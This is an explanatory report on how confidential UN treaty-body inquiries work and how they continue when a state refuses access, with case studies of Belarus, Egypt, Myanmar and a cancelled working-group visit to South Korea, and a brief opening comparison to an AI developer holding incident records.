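# Confidential international inquiries when a state or an AI developer refuses access

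## How a confidential treaty inquiry works, from complaint to request for access

In a confidential inquiry, a committee of independent experts investigates, in closed proceedings, allegations that a state has gravely or systematically violated a human rights treaty. These inquiries are difficult from the outset because the accused party often controls the place where the harm happened, the records and the witnesses. A government accused of torture, for example, runs the prison, keeps the custody register and pays the guards. A company that trains and operates advanced AI models is in a comparable position after a serious incident, because the records of what the model did are on its servers and the people who can interpret them work for it.

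Most treaties that provide for confidential inquiries separate the investigation from the visit, so the committee can still investigate if the state refuses to let it into the country.

### Treaties, States parties and treaty bodies

In a human rights treaty, states agree to respect particular rights. The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, called its States parties. A committee of experts, called a treaty body, monitors whether they comply. The United Nations' *Progress made on the alignment of working methods and practices* (2022), a secretariat paper comparing how these committees work, counts ten of them. States nominate and elect the members, who serve as independent experts, not as delegates.

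Some inquiry procedures are in the main treaty. Others are in an optional protocol, a separate agreement that adds to the main treaty and binds only the states that join it. Oxford Public International Law's *Optional Protocol to the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women* (2016), which reprints the protocol with a commentary, counted 189 States parties to the women's convention and 107 to the protocol. The committee therefore had no power to open an inquiry into some eighty states that were bound by the convention.

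Treaty bodies also hear individual complaints, which are easily confused with inquiries. Under article 22 of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment*, a person who complains to the Committee against Torture must give a name and must normally have tried domestic remedies first. The state must also have declared that it accepts such complaints. Article 20, the inquiry provision, contains none of these conditions. The "complaint" that leads to an inquiry is just information that somebody has sent in, and the sender need not be a victim or act for one. LSE (the London School of Economics) notes in a guide to the women's rights inquiry procedure that it can reach situations in which people cannot file their own complaints because of practical obstacles or fear of reprisals.

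### Six procedures compared

The table covers the six relevant procedures. Its entries for the torture convention, the women's protocol and the disappearances convention follow the treaty texts. For the protocols on disability, economic and social rights, and children, the thresholds come from the legal scholar Dulitzky's *The Committee on Enforced Disappearances*, the rule on visits comes from a chart by ISHR (the International Service for Human Rights, which trains human rights advocates), and the rule on confidentiality comes from the United Nations secretariat's paper.

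| Treaty provision | Threshold | Opting in or out | Visit | What is confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention against Torture, article 20 | Reliable information with well-founded indications of systematic torture in the state's territory | Opt-out, only on signing or joining (article 28) | Needs the state's agreement | All the proceedings; a summary account may follow |
| Optional Protocol on women, article 8 | Reliable information indicating grave or systematic violations | Opt-out, only on signing or joining (article 10) | Needs the state's consent | The conduct of the inquiry |
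| Optional Protocol on disability, article 6 | Grave or systematic violations | Opt-out | Needs the state's consent | The conduct of the inquiry |
| Optional Protocol on economic and social rights, article 11 | Grave or systematic violations | Opt-in, by declaration | Needs the state's consent | The conduct of the inquiry |
| Optional Protocol on children, article 13 | Grave or systematic violations | Opt-out | Needs the state's consent | The conduct of the inquiry |
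| Disappearances convention, article 33 | Reliable information that the state is seriously violating the convention | Neither: every State party accepts it by joining | Needs the state's agreement, and the procedure consists of the visit | No confidentiality clause; in practice the committee protects its sources |

The thresholds for opening an inquiry differ more than their similar wording suggests. Under the torture convention, the committee needs indications of a systematic practice, so one atrocious case, however well documented, does not open an inquiry. The protocols' "grave or systematic" test is looser, because a grave violation is enough without a pattern. Dulitzky groups the torture convention with the protocols under the looser phrase, but article 20 requires indications of systematic practice. He also describes all the older thresholds as more restrictive than the "seriously violating"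 of the disappearances convention. He is right about the torture convention, but the difference is slight for the women's protocol.

A state can opt out of the torture inquiry only by making a declaration when it signs or joins the treaty, and it may withdraw that declaration at any time. A state that joins without making one has accepted the procedure and cannot opt out later when allegations arise. (Dulitzky's list of procedures with an opt-out omits the women's protocol, but article 10 of that protocol allows states to opt out.) The United Nations' *Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (2008) reverses the default, so its committee may inquire only into states that have declared that they accept the procedure.

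States that join the disappearances convention must accept its inquiry procedure, which Dulitzky counts as a crucial advance. This requirement applies only to members, and only 71 states had joined by June 2022, though Dulitzky does not attribute the slow pace to the inquiry procedure.

### From the first submission to the report

An inquiry starts with information from outside the committee. Under the women's committee's procedure, according to LSE, any source may send it, from an individual to an international organisation. Staff of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (the UN's human rights secretariat) check that the submission meets the technical requirements, then pass it to the committee. The committee can ask for more information from the sender or anyone else. The United Nations secretariat notes that, to preserve confidentiality, the women's committee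 does not tell its sources what stage the proceedings have reached. A group that has sent a dossier may therefore not know whether to keep its witnesses ready or send newer material.

The committee then judges whether the information is reliable and whether the alleged violations are serious enough. The rules of procedure of all six committees let them assess reliability by examining the information, its source, or both. The secretariat found that the committees' criteria for seriousness are largely similar. Four committees, those on torture, women, children and disability, treat violations as systematic when they are organised and repeated rather than random or isolated. The Committee against Torture also has a more exact definition, under which torture is systematic when it is habitual, widespread and deliberate in at least a considerable part of the country. Gravity depends on the scale,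 prevalence, nature and impact of the violations.

A committee may also count a law towards a finding that violations are systematic, if the law allows, perpetuates or aggravates them. This helps investigators who expect to be refused access, because they can read published statutes from abroad. Showing that individual cases form a pattern tends to be harder. Ten consistent accounts from one police station, though strong evidence about that station, are rather weak evidence about the country. The committees have also had little shared written guidance. The High Commissioner recommended common guidelines on inquiries and visits in 2012, and in 2022 the secretariat was still proposing that the committees discuss them.

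Once the committee finds the information reliable and sufficient, both article 20 of the torture convention and article 8 of the women's protocol require it to invite the state to cooperate and submit observations, although ISHR says only that it "may" do so. Neither text requires the state to respond, although LSE writes that it "must". Both provide only for inviting observations and taking into account any the state submits, so the drafters evidently expected that some states would not answer. Neither text sets a deadline, so the committee has to set one itself or risk waiting for months. One drawback of the invitation is that the accused government learns from it what the committee has heard. The secretariat's paper therefore treats a source's consent as necessary before the committee uses the information or reveals who gave it.

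The committee then decides whether to open an inquiry, even if the state has not answered. It may also consider any other relevant information it has (the women's protocol says "reliable" information). Under article 18 of the torture convention, six members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so four votes can be enough on a committee of ten.

More often, though, there has been no inquiry. By 2016, nearly sixteen years after the women's protocol came into force, the women's committee had used the procedure only for Canada, Mexico and the Philippines, according to Oxford Public International Law's commentary from that year. That figure is a decade old and doesn't cover submissions the committee examined and dropped, but it suggests that even a well-founded dossier is far from certain to lead to an inquiry.

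The committee next designates one or more of its members to carry out the inquiry and report back urgently. They can adapt the inquiry to the situation. Under the women's procedure, LSE notes, they can hold hearings and call on interpreters and outside experts. The choice of members affects how a hostile government, and everyone else, receives the result. Dulitzky objects that the Committee on Enforced Disappearances included a serving Albanian diplomat, and that people moved back and forth between that committee and a UN working group on the same subject. He gives no instance in which either fact changed a finding, but a state could still cite them to dismiss a report written without its cooperation. Despite the requirement to report urgently, the women's committee's report on Mexico appeared more than a year after its members visited the country.

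The question of a visit arises only at this stage. The committee has to seek the state's cooperation throughout the inquiry, and a visit is one form of cooperation. The women's protocol provides for a visit "where warranted", so the members may conclude that they do not need one. If they do, they have to negotiate the access that would make it useful: entry to the relevant places, copies of records, and private interviews with detainees or staff. The state may agree, refuse, fail to reply, or set terms that the members cannot accept. The secretariat reported in 2022 that treaty bodies handled non-cooperation differently, and it could suggest only that they discuss the matter further.

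The designated members then submit their findings to the full committee, which examines them and sends them to the state with its comments and its suggestions or recommendations. Under the women's protocol, the state has six months to submit its observations. ISHR's chart lists six months as the general rule, but article 20 of the torture convention sets no such deadline. The separate rules on publication also differ between committees.

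After that the procedure tends to weaken. A committee may ask what the state has done, often by requesting an answer in the state's next periodic report. The United Nations secretariat saw faults in this, because the next report may be years away and the committee may end up repeating its recommendations with little practical effect. The Committee against Torture considers a return visit one or two years later the ideal check. Treaty body experts have called such visits politically sensitive and hard to pay for, and a state that refused the first visit has no obvious reason to allow a later one.

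### Consent to the visit, not to the inquiry

An inquiry can proceed against an unwilling state because article 20 of the torture convention requires the state's agreement for a visit but not for the decision to inquire. Under paragraph 2, the committee may designate members to make a confidential inquiry "if it decides that this is warranted". Under paragraph 3, the inquiry "may include" a visit "in agreement with that State Party", so it can also go ahead without one. The women's protocol follows the same structure in a single paragraph. Its committee may designate members to conduct an inquiry, which may include a visit where warranted and with the state's consent.

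The remaining paragraph requires the committee to seek the state's cooperation at all stages, but not to obtain it. A government might argue that an inquiry without its cooperation is irregular, but the wording does not support this. A committee that has written to the government, proposed dates and recorded the refusal has done what the paragraph requires. It must keep asking, which is a practical burden, because a state that refused in the first year must have the chance to change its mind in the second.

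The state did consent, in a looser sense, when it joined the treaty without opting out. It cannot opt out later because an inquiry has begun to look uncomfortable. Leaving the United Nations torture convention altogether also does little to help it avoid an inquiry. Under article 31, a withdrawal takes effect one year after the UN Secretary-General receives notice, and it does not affect any matter the committee was already considering before that date. The committee can therefore finish an inquiry into a state that has left, and it can take up a new matter during the year of notice.

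The rule allows the committee to proceed but gives it no power to compel access. Under article 20, the committee cannot order the state to produce a document or summon an official, and there is no penalty for refusal. Its members must rely on information they can obtain elsewhere, as happened in the inquiries into Belarus and Egypt after those states refused access. Article 20 also does not specify what weight, if any, the committee may give to the refusal itself.

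### Whether the disappearances procedure survives a refusal

Article 33 of the disappearances convention allows the committee, on receiving reliable information of serious violations and after consulting the state, to ask one or more members "to undertake a visit and report back". Unlike the other inquiry procedures, it has no separate inquiry to which a visit can be added. Dulitzky and the United Nations secretariat both discuss it alongside those procedures, which is reasonable for most purposes, but the difference becomes serious when the state refuses a visit.

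Dulitzky reads the text as making refusal the exception. Paragraph 3 allows the committee to postpone or cancel a visit "upon a substantiated request by the State Party", and he infers that a state must give reasonable grounds for turning the committee away. Article 26(9) could also support his reading, because it requires each State Party to cooperate with the committee and assist its members in their work. Article 20 of the torture convention imposes no such duty. On this reading, a state that refuses a visit without giving reasons breaches its obligations.

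Paragraph 4 of article 33 in the United Nations text begins "If the State Party agrees to the visit", so in practice the state can refuse. Under paragraph 5, the committee sends its observations and recommendations "following its visit", so the article does not provide for them if no visit takes place. It would be a stretch, but one could argue that members may prepare a report from exile testimony and published records while they wait for an answer. Nothing forbids this, but article 33, unlike the other treaties, gives such a report no standing.

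A state can delay a visit for years without refusing it, as Mexico did. Dulitzky dates the committee's request for a visit to 2013 and counts eight years of exchanges before Mexico accepted on 30 August 2021. He also places the request at the committee's tenth session, which took place after February 2015 according to the session dates in his footnotes, so the delay may have been shorter. Four committee members visited Mexico from 15 to 26 November 2021. They went to 13 states, met with more than 85 public institutions and hundreds of victims, and attended exhumations. The committee published its report five months later. More than 48,000 people disappeared in Mexico between 2013 and 2021, and the official register gained 112 names during the visit.

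The committee continued to act in the meantime, because it has powers that do not depend on a visit. Relatives of a disappeared person can ask it for urgent action under article 30. By September 2021 it had registered 437 such requests concerning Mexico and put the alleged facts in each to the government. Under article 29, it can ask a state for additional information at any time. Article 34 comes closest to an inquiry without entry. If the committee receives well-founded indications that enforced disappearance is widespread or systematic in a state's territory, it may bring the matter urgently to the UN General Assembly without the state's consent, after seeking all relevant information from that state.

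Article 34 has a higher threshold, and the committee long hesitated to use it. It had never done so when Dulitzky finished his chapter in 2023, although it had described disappearances across much of Mexico as generalised or widespread on at least three occasions. It took the first step in April 2025, when it opened the procedure over Mexico. A refusal therefore ends the article 33 procedure, but the committee can still act against the state under article 34, where it has to meet a different test and send the result to a political body.

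### When a condition amounts to a refusal

Governments seldom need to refuse a visit outright, because they can accept it in principle and reject the terms that would let investigators learn anything. South Korea did something close to this in November 2026 with the Working Group on Arbitrary Detention, although that group is not a treaty body. It consists of five independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council, an elected body of UN member states. The UN calls it a special procedure, which means that its mandate comes from the Council and no treaty obliges a state to deal with it.

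The group was to visit from 23 November to 4 December. According to The Korea Times' *UN detention experts' visit to Korea postponed amid dispute over unannounced inspections* (2026), the government accepted the request in January and consulted the group from July to November. OhmyNews, a Korean news site, reports that the government had settled the dates as early as August 2025. On 15 September 2026 the government told the Human Rights Council that it was ready to provide all the support the visit needed. The two sides then failed to agree on whether the experts could enter prisons and other detention facilities unannounced. The government proposed that the experts give notice of the sites they meant to inspect, but they declined, citing their rules. On 17 November, six days before the start, the group's web page listed the visit as "Cancelled by the State".

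The foreign ministry described the visit as "postponed". It argued that Korean law might not permit unannounced inspections, that it needed more time for consultations, and that the group's terms of reference for country visits do not bind Korea. Lee Han-jae, a public-interest lawyer whom OhmyNews interviewed, disputed the first point. He said the provisions the justice ministry relied on govern prison tours by members of the public. OhmyNews adds that the rules of Korea's human rights commission allow it to enter places of detention without notice when the matter is urgent or when notice would defeat the purpose.

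Lee also invoked the principle that a state cannot plead domestic law to excuse a failure to cooperate internationally. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because it assumes an international obligation, and the ministry's position was that the terms of reference create none. The ministry seems to have been right on this legal point, but that does not make its offer a reasonable substitute. The group wanted to see places of detention as they are on an ordinary day, and a warden with several days' notice can move a detainee or repaint a cell. Notice of the city or the week would have done little harm to the inquiry, but notice of the sites defeated most of the visit's purpose.

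An investigator can tell conditions from refusals by what the state asks for. A state that asks for security escorts, an interpreter's credentials or a later month is negotiating. A state that insists on choosing the witnesses, sitting in on the interviews or knowing the sites in advance has withheld access, however it describes its position publicly. Some disputes will fall in between, and an investigator should record what each side proposed, when and why, because the same missed visit can be described as either "postponed" or "cancelled".

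A planned visit can fall through without anyone refusing access. Another UN working group, on enforced disappearances, was due to visit South Korea in June 2025 but did not, and the Center for Global Law and Justice's *Visit to Republic of Korea, UN WG on enforced or involuntary disappearances* gives the budget as the reason.

In a dispute like the one over unannounced entry, a treaty body's inquiry under article 20 of the torture convention or article 8 of the women's protocol would have continued without a visit. The state could still have withheld its agreement to a visit, so the legal force of any terms of reference would hardly have mattered. Korean civil society had already done much of the groundwork. On 11 September, 34 organisations had sent the working group a joint report on detention in the country, and they were preparing meetings with people who had been detained. The treaty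 body's designated members could have kept working from that report and looked for other ways to reach those people.

### Other bodies that investigate states

Other bodies can examine similar allegations under different rules. The Human Rights Council can vote to set up a commission of inquiry into any country, whatever treaties it has joined, and these commissions normally report in public. Unlike a treaty body's inquiry, a commission needs the support of a political majority. Under the Moscow Mechanism of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, a security body of 57 states, one participating state backed by at least nine others can send experts to examine a serious threat to human rights in another, even if that state objects. These experts too may have to work from outside the country. Courts can make binding decisions in disputes between parties. Under Article 30 of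 the United Nations torture convention, only a State party can take another to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, and only if negotiation fails and the two cannot agree within six months on how to organise an arbitration. A state can exclude this option when it joins the convention.

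## Inquiries that went on after access was refused

The Committee against Torture has completed at least three inquiries without getting the visit it asked for, one into Belarus and two into Egypt. A commission of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, did the same for Myanmar, under different rules and with much more evidence taken directly from witnesses. Belarus refused a visit, Egypt discussed terms for months without agreeing to any, and Myanmar's military rulers did not answer the commission's letters.

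### Belarus, 2020 to 2023

Belarus opted out of the inquiry procedure when it joined the torture convention in 1987, but it withdrew the opt-out on 3 October 2001. Without that withdrawal, the committee could not have opened an inquiry into what happened in 2020.

Belarus held a presidential election on 9 August 2020. After a landslide was announced for the sitting president, Aleksandr Lukashenko, largely peaceful protests broke out across the country and the security forces responded with violence. On 4 September two Belarusian organisations, the Human Rights Center "Viasna" and the Belarusian Helsinki Committee, wrote to the UN Committee against Torture alleging systematic torture. According to the summary account in the committee's *Report of the Committee against Torture* (2024), 47 citizens signed the statement. The organisations attached testimonies from 112 people who said they had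 been tortured, and a document detailing the incidents.

The committee moved more slowly. Its chair exchanged letters with Belarus's ambassador in Geneva, and a meeting followed on 24 June 2021. In July 2021, ten months after the submission, the committee decided that the information was reliable and contained well-founded indications of systematic torture, and it invited Belarus to comment. It met the ambassador on 13 May 2022, and the government submitted its observations on 2 June.

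Belarus denied all the allegations, questioned the credibility of the sources, and said it could not verify the information because the submission was collective. It reported that its investigators had received about 5,000 complaints of unlawful conduct by police, interior troops and other officers on election day and afterwards, and had decided in every case not to open criminal proceedings. It said many of the "so-called victims" were implicated in public disorder or threats against officials, and that the files on more than 500 of them had gone to court. The government described the protests as mass riots that it had needed to stop, and said its officers were facing "immense informational pressure".

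The objection about verification is partly fair, because a government can't investigate a beating without knowing who was beaten, where and when. But organisations also have good reason to be careful with names when the state is prosecuting people who say its officers beat them. Belarus also had about 5,000 complaints of its own to work from, and its investigators opened no criminal case on any of them. The committee learned from the government's own figure what happened to people who complained, though the figure doesn't prove that any particular complaint was true.

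On 26 July 2022 the committee opened the inquiry and designated two of its members, Claude Heller and Ana Racu, to carry it out. On 3 August it asked to visit Belarus. Belarus replied on 5 September that the allegations were neither truthful nor objective, and it did not consent to a visit. It offered to keep cooperating through the routine periodic reporting that every State party undergoes, but the committee continued the inquiry.

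From then on, the published summary describes only a review of documents. The committee read its own earlier conclusions on Belarus and those of the Human Rights Committee, the treaty body for civil and political rights. It also read four Human Rights Council resolutions and the findings of an examination that the Council had requested from the High Commissioner for Human Rights. Another source was the report of the expert whom European states had appointed under the Moscow Mechanism, who had concluded that the first period of violence after the election amounted to systematic torture, meant mainly to punish and intimidate demonstrators. Ten non-governmental organisations supplied further reports, including a forensic assessment of 50 cases. One of the ten, the Belarusian Helsinki Committee, had co-written the original complaint, so its reports were hardly independent support for it.

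The summary records meetings with the ambassador but no interviews with victims, doctors or former officers. The committee had long allowed organisations to join its closed meetings remotely, so it could probably have questioned people outside the country. Its members may have spoken to witnesses and not disclosed it in order to protect them, but nothing published supports this. As far as the published record shows, the 112 testimonies reached the committee in writing, through the organisations that submitted them.

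The committee adopted its report at its 76th session, in spring 2023. It found that police, prison guards and security officers had routinely tortured detainees in police stations, prisons and transport vehicles to intimidate them, extract incriminating statements and punish dissent. It described sexual violence by state agents, and threats of it, as "widespread, habitual and deliberate". Prosecutors and other officials had made the torture easier by failing to act on complaints. The committee reached "the inescapable conclusion that torture is a systematic practice in Belarus".

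Belarus rejected the findings in July 2023 and objected, among other things, that the committee had not collaborated with it on the report. This complaint is weak because Belarus had refused the main form of collaboration the committee offered, though it had twice sent written observations, which the committee set out in its summary. Belarus also withheld consent to publication, but the committee published the summary account in its annual report of June 2024.

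### Egypt, 1991 to 1996

Egypt's government never explicitly refused access during the committee's first inquiry into the country. The inquiry began in November 1991, when the committee considered information from Amnesty International and asked for more facts, including statistics. By spring 1992 it also had reports by the UN's special rapporteur on torture and material from other organisations. On 5 May 1992 it invited Egypt to comment by 31 August.

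Egypt's replies came in October and November, a couple of months late. The UN Committee against Torture's *Summary account of the results of the proceedings* (1996) records that this was too late for the November session, because the committee needed the replies in all its working languages. The committee put the matter off for five months, until April 1993, when it opened the inquiry and designated Alexis Dipanda Mouelle and Bent Sorensen to conduct it.

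Egypt cooperated for a while. It asked the two members for a list of questions and answered them, and it chose an Egyptian human rights expert to meet the members in early November 1993. On 18 November the committee asked to visit Egypt by 15 March 1994. It assured the government that the purpose was to find out, with the government's cooperation, whether torture was systematic, and not to accuse Egypt.

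Egypt replied on 31 December, the last day allowed, that it was entirely ready to discuss a framework for a visit. On 28 January 1994 the two members sent Egypt proposals for the visit and the committee's general principles for such missions, but got no answer. They raised the matter again with Egypt's representative at a closed meeting on 28 April. The committee then asked for a visit by 17 September and said, as it had not the first time, that the inquiry would continue if Egypt refused or failed to reply by 17 June. On 15 June Egypt offered to send officials to Geneva.

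The two members accepted the offer of talks. On 3 November 1994 they met Egypt's ambassador and four senior officials from the justice and interior ministries, and they took the delegation's views into account when drafting their conclusions. The committee endorsed those conclusions on 14 November. Egypt later insisted that it had never protested against the request for a visit and had only wanted to settle the framework. That may be literally true, but a government that wants to settle terms normally responds to a draft of them. Because the committee had attached a consequence to its deadline, it could stop waiting without having to prove that Egypt was acting in bad faith.

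Egypt answered the allegations more fully than Belarus later did. It described torture as exceptional individual crimes that prosecutors and courts were dealing with, and it supplied statistics on prison sentences for offenders and compensation for victims. It said that most of the accusations concerned people accused or convicted of terrorism, and that these people or their supporters had made the accusations up to prevent a conviction. Extremist groups were killing tourists, police and officials at the time, and the committee condemned the attacks. The committee also accepted that Egypt had laws and courts that should generally have been able to combat torture, although it found the remedies slow.

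The two sides disagreed most sharply about State Security Intelligence, the agency named in most of the allegations. The government denied that the agency tortured, detained or even interrogated anyone, and said its premises were administrative buildings. Several organisations consistently described people being tortured in those buildings and in military camps of the Central Security Forces. They added that nobody inspected these places because the law on prisons did not cover them. The government's own information weakened its position, because it indicated that no member of the agency had been investigated or prosecuted since the convention came into force for Egypt in June 1987.

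An unannounced visit to one of the buildings might have shown whether it held prisoners. The committee wrote that a visit "would have been extremely useful to complete the inquiry". Without one, it relied on the number of allegations, the variety of their sources and their agreement on the methods, the places and the authorities responsible. It concluded that the security forces, especially State Security Intelligence, practised torture systematically. It published the summary in 1996 over Egypt's objections.

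### Egypt again, 2012 to 2017

In March 2012 Alkarama, an organisation that documents human rights abuses in Arab countries, asked the committee to open a second inquiry into Egypt. Alkarama had already sent more than 150 Egyptian cases to other UN experts. According to its *CAT Art20 Egypt*, the committee decided in November 2012 that the information reliably indicated systematic torture and invited Egypt to comment. A year later the committee asked to visit.

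Alkarama writes that Egypt refused to allow a visit. The World Organisation Against Torture (OMCT) writes more cautiously in *Committee Against Torture's inquiry highlights systematic torture in Egypt* (2017) that the committee had received no positive answer and decided in November 2014 to continue without a visit. By OMCT's account, Egypt delayed the committee for a full year, possibly without ever refusing, much as it had in 1994.

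Egypt did reply to the allegations in 2013 and 2014, pointing to constitutional and legislative guarantees against torture. The committee responded that there was "a serious dissonance between law and practice". Egypt also attacked Alkarama's reliability and, according to OMCT, dismissed the allegations as hearsay without supporting evidence. The hearsay objection has some merit, since a committee working from dossiers depends on what others say they were told, but the committee had asked to visit and Egypt had not allowed it.

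Power changed hands in Egypt during the inquiry, and Alkarama's reports covered rule by the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, the presidency of Mohamed Morsi and the government of Abdel Fattah al-Sisi. This coverage allowed the committee to say that torture had stayed systematic despite the changes of power. Alkarama sent eight follow-up reports, roughly one every six months, so the committee did not have to judge Egypt in 2015 on a dossier from early 2012.

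Alkarama claims rather too much credit for the findings, which it attributes to cases it supplied between 2012 and 2016. According to the UN library's entry, the UN Committee against Torture adopted its *Report on the inquiry into Egypt carried out pursuant to article 20* (2016) at its session of 9 November to 9 December 2015, so the last follow-up report, from October 2016, came too late to affect the finding. Alkarama also acknowledges on the same page that UN bodies and other organisations had sent reports that agreed with its own.

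The committee again found that torture was systematic. Sources it considered reliable said that officials routinely used torture to force confessions, often from people arrested for their politics or for demonstrating, and that impunity was widespread. Egypt (2016) answered the 21-page report with 54 pages of observations. It said that it was already carrying out some of the recommendations but rejected others, including those to end incommunicado detention and to create an independent authority to investigate torture. The committee published its summary account on 23 June 2017.

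The government knew from November 2012 that the committee was considering the allegations. But the inquiry was confidential, and Mohamed Lotfy, who directs the Egyptian Commission for Rights and Freedoms, told OMCT that he heard about it "quite late", from sources and friends. His organisation was publishing information about torture in prisons and by the security services throughout, and he could only hope that the committee had taken it into account. If the organisation had known what the committee needed, it could have sent evidence chosen for the inquiry.

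### Myanmar, 2022 to 2023

The ILO's inquiry into Myanmar had a different legal basis from the treaty-body inquiries. Under article 26 of the ILO Constitution, the organisation's Governing Body can appoint a commission of inquiry to examine whether a member state is keeping a labour convention it has ratified. The Governing Body can act on a complaint or, as it did over Myanmar in March 2022, on its own initiative. It appointed three members, two of them judges, to examine whether Myanmar was keeping two conventions it had ratified in 1955, one on freedom of association and one on forced labour. The ILO, founded in 1919, had used the procedure only 13 times before, according to *UN probe finds Myanmar army using forced labour*, an AFP story in Frontier Myanmar.

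The ILO inquiry arose from the military coup in Myanmar on 1 February 2021. The generals held power, but neither the UN nor the ILO had recognised them as the government. The ILO's legal adviser said this was no obstacle, because writing to the people in control did not amount to recognising them. The commission held that the military was answerable for its conduct as an agent of the state. The commission's rules of procedure already provided that a refusal to cooperate would not affect the completion of the inquiry.

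Myanmar's military authorities told the ILO in June 2022 that they objected to its commission, which had not yet held its first session. The commission's report, *Towards Freedom and Dignity in Myanmar* (ILO, 2023), describes three letters the commission sent them, dated 7 September 2022, 12 January 2023 and 23 May 2023. In January the commission raised the possibility of travelling to Myanmar and asked for assurances that nobody who spoke to it would suffer for doing so. It received no direct reply to any letter and could not visit the country.

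In June 2023, Myanmar's mission in Geneva wrote to the ILO's permanent office, suggesting that the authorities might consider cooperating if Myanmar could take part in ILO meetings again. The commission could not grant this. On 7 July, three days before the commission's final session, the mission sent the office a document responding to some of the allegations. The commission took it into account even though it arrived late and was not sent to the commission directly.

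The investigators had meanwhile planned to take evidence in Thailand, India and Bangladesh, as the ILO's earlier commission on forced labour in Myanmar had done before it reported in 1998. Thailand and India agreed. Bangladesh declined, saying that a neighbouring country should keep its distance, so the commission could not hold its planned session in Cox's Bazar. It held sessions in Bangkok, New Delhi and Geneva in February 2023, and met again online in March, April and May.

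The commission obtained testimony from 107 witnesses in all. Some testified in person, others by video link, and some gave written statements in addition to speaking or instead of it. The total includes those who only gave written statements, and the commission's description of its procedure gives no separate figure for those it questioned in person or by video. The witnesses were between 21 and 71 years old, and some were still in Myanmar when they testified. Some described what had happened to them or to people close to them, while others were specialists who could explain the wider situation. Many also handed over photographs, police reports, arrest warrants or court orders.

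All three members of the commission sat for every hearing, and they usually heard witnesses one at a time. They established each witness's identity, asked the witness to confirm that nobody had pressed them to appear, and had them solemnly promise to tell the truth. The published accounts of the Belarus inquiry and the first Egypt inquiry don't mention the committee taking these ordinary precautions with anyone. The commission could also watch witnesses answer and follow up on a vague date, while a committee with only written testimony has to rely on whoever took it down to have asked.

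Because the inquiry was public, it also received evidence from many sources. The commission openly invited governments, unions, employers and human rights organisations to submit information. Eleven governments answered, although four of them said they had nothing relevant on at least some points. The UN's human rights office described incidents of forced labour. The opposition National Unity Government also sent a submission, as did organisations that the commission had not asked. Many of these contributors might not have known about the inquiry if it had been confidential.

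The hearings were private, and the commission will keep their records closed permanently because so many witnesses feared the military. It removed identifying details from the evidence in its report unless a witness had agreed to be named. But the ILO made public that an inquiry was taking place, who was conducting it and everything it concluded. The Committee against Torture, by contrast, publishes at most a summary account of its inquiries.

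In its report of 4 August 2023, the commission found violations of both conventions. Trade unionists had suffered killings, arbitrary arrest, sham trials and torture because of their union work, and women who led unions had faced particularly violent treatment, including sexual violence. The commission concluded that nobody could freely exercise the rights in the convention on freedom of association under these conditions. It also found that the military systematically forced people to work for it, including as porters, guides and human shields. It was more guarded about private employers, finding that the evidence pointed at first sight to situations in which overtime "may, in certain cases" have amounted to forced labour.

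### How many inquiries have continued without a visit

The published record supports a count of at least three treaty-body inquiries that went on after access was refused, one into Belarus and two into Egypt, or four if Myanmar is included. The true figure may well be higher. The Committee against Torture does not have to publish a summary account of an inquiry, so it could finish one without a visit and the public would have no record of it.

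A recent inquiry into Mexico almost certainly doesn't belong in the count, because Mexico seems to have allowed visits. In August 2025 the UN's disability committee adopted a report on people confined in institutions because of a disability. The report found serious and systematic violations by Mexico, according to the committee's statement in Disability Rights International's *Independent living and community inclusion, access to justice, and reparations* (2026). The committee's *Report on the investigation into Mexico* (2026) doesn't describe the procedure, which is covered in a separate paper. But Disability Rights International's *Presentation of the Inquiry Report and recommendations* (2026), a notice for an event about the findings, mentions UN representatives visiting psychiatric facilities, orphanages and children's group homes. The organisation had petitioned for the inquiry and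 wanted people to take the result seriously, but it would have had little reason to invent visits that Mexico could have denied at once.

An inquiry can take a long time even when the state lets investigators in. The UN's committee on children's rights visited France in October 2023 to examine the treatment of unaccompanied migrant children. It published its finding of grave and systematic violations two years later, according to JURIST's *UN committee finds France violated rights of unaccompanied migrant children* (2025). By comparison, the Belarus summary came out less than two years after Belarus turned down a visit.

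### How long they took

Much of the delay in the three torture inquiries came before the committee requested a visit or after it gave up on one. In each inquiry, the committee took 20 to 24 months from the first information to its first request for a visit. Belarus took 33 days to refuse outright, a far shorter delay than Egypt caused by being willing to discuss terms. Once the committee had given up on entry, it reached a finding in about five months in the first Egypt inquiry, eight in Belarus and a year in the second Egypt inquiry. Publication then took another 12 to 18 months.

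In the table, the time in brackets runs from the date in the second column. The ILO commission looks much faster because its time is counted from the Governing Body's decision to investigate, while the others are counted from when the committee received or first considered a complaint. Measured from the decision to open an inquiry, the Belarus inquiry took about nine months, the ILO commission about sixteen and the first Egypt inquiry about nineteen.

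| Inquiry | Start | Visit refused or not agreed | Finding | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, first inquiry | November 1991, committee considers Amnesty International's information | 15 June 1994, Egypt offers talks in Geneva instead (2 years 7 months) | 14 November 1994 (3 years) | Text adopted 7 May 1996 for the annual report (4 years 6 months) |
| Egypt, second inquiry | March 2012, Alkarama's complaint | November 2014, committee goes on without a positive answer (2 years 8 months) | November–December 2015 (about 3 years 8 months) | 23 June 2017 (5 years 3 months) |
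| Belarus | 4 September 2020, complaint by two organisations | 5 September 2022, consent withheld (2 years) | Spring 2023 (about 2 years 8 months) | Annual report dated 21 June 2024 (3 years 9 months) |
| Myanmar, ILO commission | March 2022, Governing Body's decision | 29 June 2022, authorities reject the inquiry as a whole (3 months) | 4 August 2023 (about 1 year 4 months) | By October 2023 (about 1 year 6 months) |

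## Hearing witnesses at a distance

The Committee against Torture's current rules let the members running an inquiry hold hearings with or without a visit. The committee's published accounts of Belarus and the first Egypt inquiry, however, record no hearings like those the ILO commission held on Myanmar. Other treaty bodies have narrower rules, so investigators need to check which rules apply before inviting anyone to testify.

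### Whether a hearing needs the state's consent

Under rule 87 of the July 2023 rules of the UN Committee against Torture, the designated members may hold hearings "as they deem appropriate", but they must settle the conditions and guarantees "in cooperation with the State party concerned". The better reading is that a state cannot block a hearing by refusing to cooperate, though a government could argue otherwise. Rule 86 requires the state's "agreement" to a visit, while rule 87 uses the weaker word "cooperation" for hearings. Rule 84 also lets the members choose their own methods of work. They should still write to the state about the hearings and ask it not to obstruct witnesses or retaliate against them, as rule 87 requires. They can do both without naming anyone.

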